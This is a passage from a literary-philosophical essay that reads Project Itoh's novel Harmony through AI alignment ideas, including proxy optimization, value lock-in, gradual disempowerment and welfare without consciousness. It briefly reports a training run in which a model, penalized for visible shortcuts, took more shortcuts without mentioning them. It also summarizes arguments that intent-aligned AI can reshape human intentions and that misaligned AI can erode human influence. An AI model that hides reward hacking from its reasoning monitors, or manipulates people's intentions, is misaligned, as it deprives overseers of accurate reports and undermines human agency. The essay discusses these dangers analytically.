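|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| The admedistration | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| The shutdown | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An optimizer that scores only health and calm picks the shutdown, giving up all remaining conscious life for the last five points. Anyone who adds the two columns picks ordinary care. If one point of conscious life is worth *w* points of health and calm, the shutdown wins only when *w* is below 1/8, ordinary care wins only when *w* is above 3/8, and the admedistration wins in between. So on these numbers, a society that undervalues consciousness ends up with lifeism well before it values consciousness so little that it would choose to end it. This fits the novel, where most citizens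 like their society and have never asked for anything like the Harmony program.

Itoh shows health failing as a proxy for welfare well before the end of the novel. Suicides rise among people in excellent physical health, and DummyMe reports that Tuan is perfectly healthy while she smokes. A high-ranking character whom Nicoll mentions judges the Nazis roughly as someone would who cared only about health. The character observes that Hitler was a vegetarian and tried to ban smoking, and seems to regard genocide as an unfortunate distraction from the Nazis' sounder public health policies.

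In real AI systems too, a better measurement can hide a worsening problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

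Adding contentment to the objective, by asking people how they feel and stopping when they complain, would not rule out the Harmony program, because the program changes what people want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) similarly argues that an AI system that tries to satisfy human intentions, and understands them perfectly, may still change those intentions as part of its best strategy. It concludes that AI safety needs to protect human agency itself. In the novel, adjusting everyone's midbrain until their desires agree is much easier than building a society that suits several billion different people.

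Taillandier connects this to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that people had altered their environment so radically that they must now alter themselves to live in it. He adds that the novel's nanotechnology serves life as a process to be kept going indefinitely, rather than human beings. This describes well how a proxy can replace the goal it stood for. Lifeism began by protecting people because their lives mattered to them, and it ends by keeping them alive without the consciousness that allowed anything to matter to them.

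### A society with nobody to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". In his account, competition could produce such a society if conscious thought turns out to be an inefficient way of getting work done. Minds without it could then displace minds that have it, and every step might look like ordinary economic progress.

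Itoh reaches a similar outcome without any competition. The same people keep their bodies and homes, but somebody switches off their consciousness out of something like kindness. They still laugh as though they were amused. The epilogue's narrator reports, "There was no “me” to feel pain," and says that "society" has replaced that "me".

How bad this is depends partly on whether welfare requires consciousness, which philosophers dispute. Gwen Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that many philosophers assume it does without a compelling reason. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that artificial systems could have welfare even if they feel nothing. On one leading theory, a life goes well when its owner gets what they want, so if a machine can really want things, its life can go well or badly whether or not it is conscious.

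Andrew Y. Lee defends the other side in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, arguing that consciousness is what makes something a subject of welfare. This view allows for goods and harms that go unfelt. A friend's secret betrayal may be bad for someone who never finds out, but only because that person is a conscious being.

If Lee is right, and if the Harmony program ends experience altogether, the epilogue contains no welfare, and the 100 in the toy table would measure only the condition of several billion bodies. On the view in *AI Wellbeing*, people who always want what they are going to get could be doing extremely well, even without experience. But a defender of that view should hesitate, because the program supplied both the wants and their satisfaction, and many who think that getting what one wants is good make an exception for wants that somebody else has engineered. Those who think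 that a good life also needs friendship or achievement would have to decide whether people who cry "as though they were sad" can have friends.

Miach's case is that the program ends suffering, so she doesn't need to show that anyone benefits. She has also suffered more than anybody who might argue with her. She could draw on the philosopher David Benatar, who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. By that standard, an unconscious world has a real advantage and no matching drawback.

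Benatar's principle supports Miach less than it seems to. He applies it to people who never come into existence, and he separates whether a life is worth starting from whether it is worth continuing. The adults with WatchMe are already alive and have pleasures to lose, and most of them are content. Miach treats everyone for a condition that a few people have. Offering the program only to volunteers would have answered most of her complaint and left everyone else alone, but Miach, who as a girl declared that her body was her own, no longer thinks in terms of consent.

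Her argument also works only if the program ends experience as well as deliberation. If people could still feel pain afterwards, they would have lost only the self that could object to it, and there might be as much suffering as before.

### Who could undo it

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values lasts for a very long time and nobody can revise it any more. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term for the event that causes this state. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that lock-in would be dangerous even if the values seemed good, because past societies were also sure of their morals and many of them kept slaves. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes ways that advanced technology could make values last. For example, people could modify their own minds, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again.

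The Harmony program does this to people who haven't chosen it. Taillandier traces its name to the Greek *harmos*, which he glosses as the fastening of a door, and contrasts it with *harmonia*, the joining of different things. He also says that the ending "naturalizes" history, meaning that an arrangement people made comes to look like the way things are. People then have no reason to revise the values behind it.

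Some of the lock-in happens earlier. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He, Chugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what the users write next. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the paper found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out, which is consistent with such a loop. Itoh's social assessment scores work in a comparable way, since citizens judge one another by standards they learned from earlier judgements. The citizens are also losing knowledge of their history, and people who don't know that anyone ever lived differently will find it hard to argue for change. Nicoll notes that the Nazi genocide is becoming obscure as school curricula change, and that the novel describes the Second World War as a conflict between Japan and "the two nations of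 America".

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives a mathematical reason to keep a machine's objective open to revision. It models a machine that pursues an incomplete objective in a world with limited resources, and identifies conditions under which the machine eventually drives the total value of the outcome arbitrarily low. The outcome improves if a person can keep updating the objective as things go wrong. The admedistrations were over-optimizing before the shutdown, but someone like Tuan could still notice and, in principle, tell people. The Harmony program removes the people who might update the objective.

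It doesn't remove all of them or destroy the means of reversing the change. Nuada's team switched Miach's consciousness off and then on again, so the technology works in both directions. But nobody under the program has a motive to reverse the change. Itoh writes that "several billion people" with WatchMe have changed, which leaves two groups who might want to.

Children in the admedistrations receive WatchMe only when they grow up. Unless the new society starts installing it earlier, each generation will be conscious through its school years, among parents and teachers who are not, and will then face what Tuan, Cian and Miach faced, with far more to lose. Some of these children would surely object, but they would have little power, and the adults would install WatchMe in them without any of the doubts a conscious parent might feel. To last, the order would have to switch off consciousness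 again in each new generation of teenagers.

People outside the admedistrations can object, but their objections might not matter. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* predicts that people who use AI will outcompete those who avoid it at work and in politics, so that the avoiders lose their say in the systems that run the world. Itoh's outsiders already depend on visitors like Tuan for advanced medicine. But Miach has shown that whoever gets into WatchMe can steer the people who carry it. An outsider who learned to do the same might restore their consciousness, or might decide they are more useful without it.

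Savaedi and Alavi Nia think the novel leaves people some hope of recovering their subjectivity by defying the system. After the last chapter, that hope rests almost entirely on these two groups. Disaster could also end the arrangement, since the Chechen group coped so badly with unusual stress. But a society that collapses because it can't respond to a new disease hasn't revised its values, and its survivors would have gained very little from the weakness of the lock-in.

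So the ending is probably a lock-in for the adults who carry WatchMe, as long as their surroundings stay stable. The lock-in is much less secure for humanity as a whole.

### An optimizer, a slow surrender or a coup

No AI runs this world. WatchMe monitors and prescribes, but people designed it, decided what counts as health, and give the order at the end. This seriously limits what the novel can show about machines, but the idea of a proxy still applies. Institutions were chasing bad targets long before computers, and Russell's argument about omitted variables applies to a ministry as well as to a program. Unlike a program, though, a ministry employs people who can refuse, and it usually moves more slowly.

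Nuada's group refused for decades to run the Harmony program, which is harder to reconcile with the over-optimization reading. A system optimizing only for calm would have run the program as soon as it worked. The group held back because its members knew the program would destroy consciousness, and they counted that as a loss.

The toy table can represent what happened to them. If ordinary care is no longer an option, the admedistration beats the shutdown by 135 to 100 for someone who gives both columns full weight. But if Miach's ultimatum spreads enough murder and panic to reduce health and calm under the admedistration from 95 to below 60, the shutdown comes out ahead, even though nobody's values have changed. A threat can therefore produce the same choice as a bad objective, and the plot describes a threat. Over-optimization explains the society that made Miach desperate, and perhaps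 why anybody thought of keeping such a program in reserve, but it doesn't explain the decision to run it.

A more recent idea, gradual disempowerment, is that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a single optimizer or any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. A government that needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably satisfied. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in the others.

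Much of *Harmony* resembles this. The admedistrations took over decisions about food, medicine and art one at a time, for good reasons and mostly with the public's approval, and the book has no villain at the top. This pattern fits the decades after the Maelstrom better than the idea of a misaligned optimizer does.

Kulveit and colleagues, however, worry about people the economy no longer needs, whereas a lifeist society needs everyone and sincerely regards them as precious resources. Tuan's neighbours go on working and shopping after the change, just as Nuada said they would. In the argument about AI, being needed protects people because a government has to consider that they might withhold their work or make trouble. Itoh imagines workers who no longer resist, so being needed would not protect them.

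The last step is sudden. A handful of scientists had secretly put a switch in everyone's head and lied about it, and a smaller group frightened the scientists into using it. That is closer to a coup than to a gradual surrender, though gradual surrender is the reason everyone had the switch.
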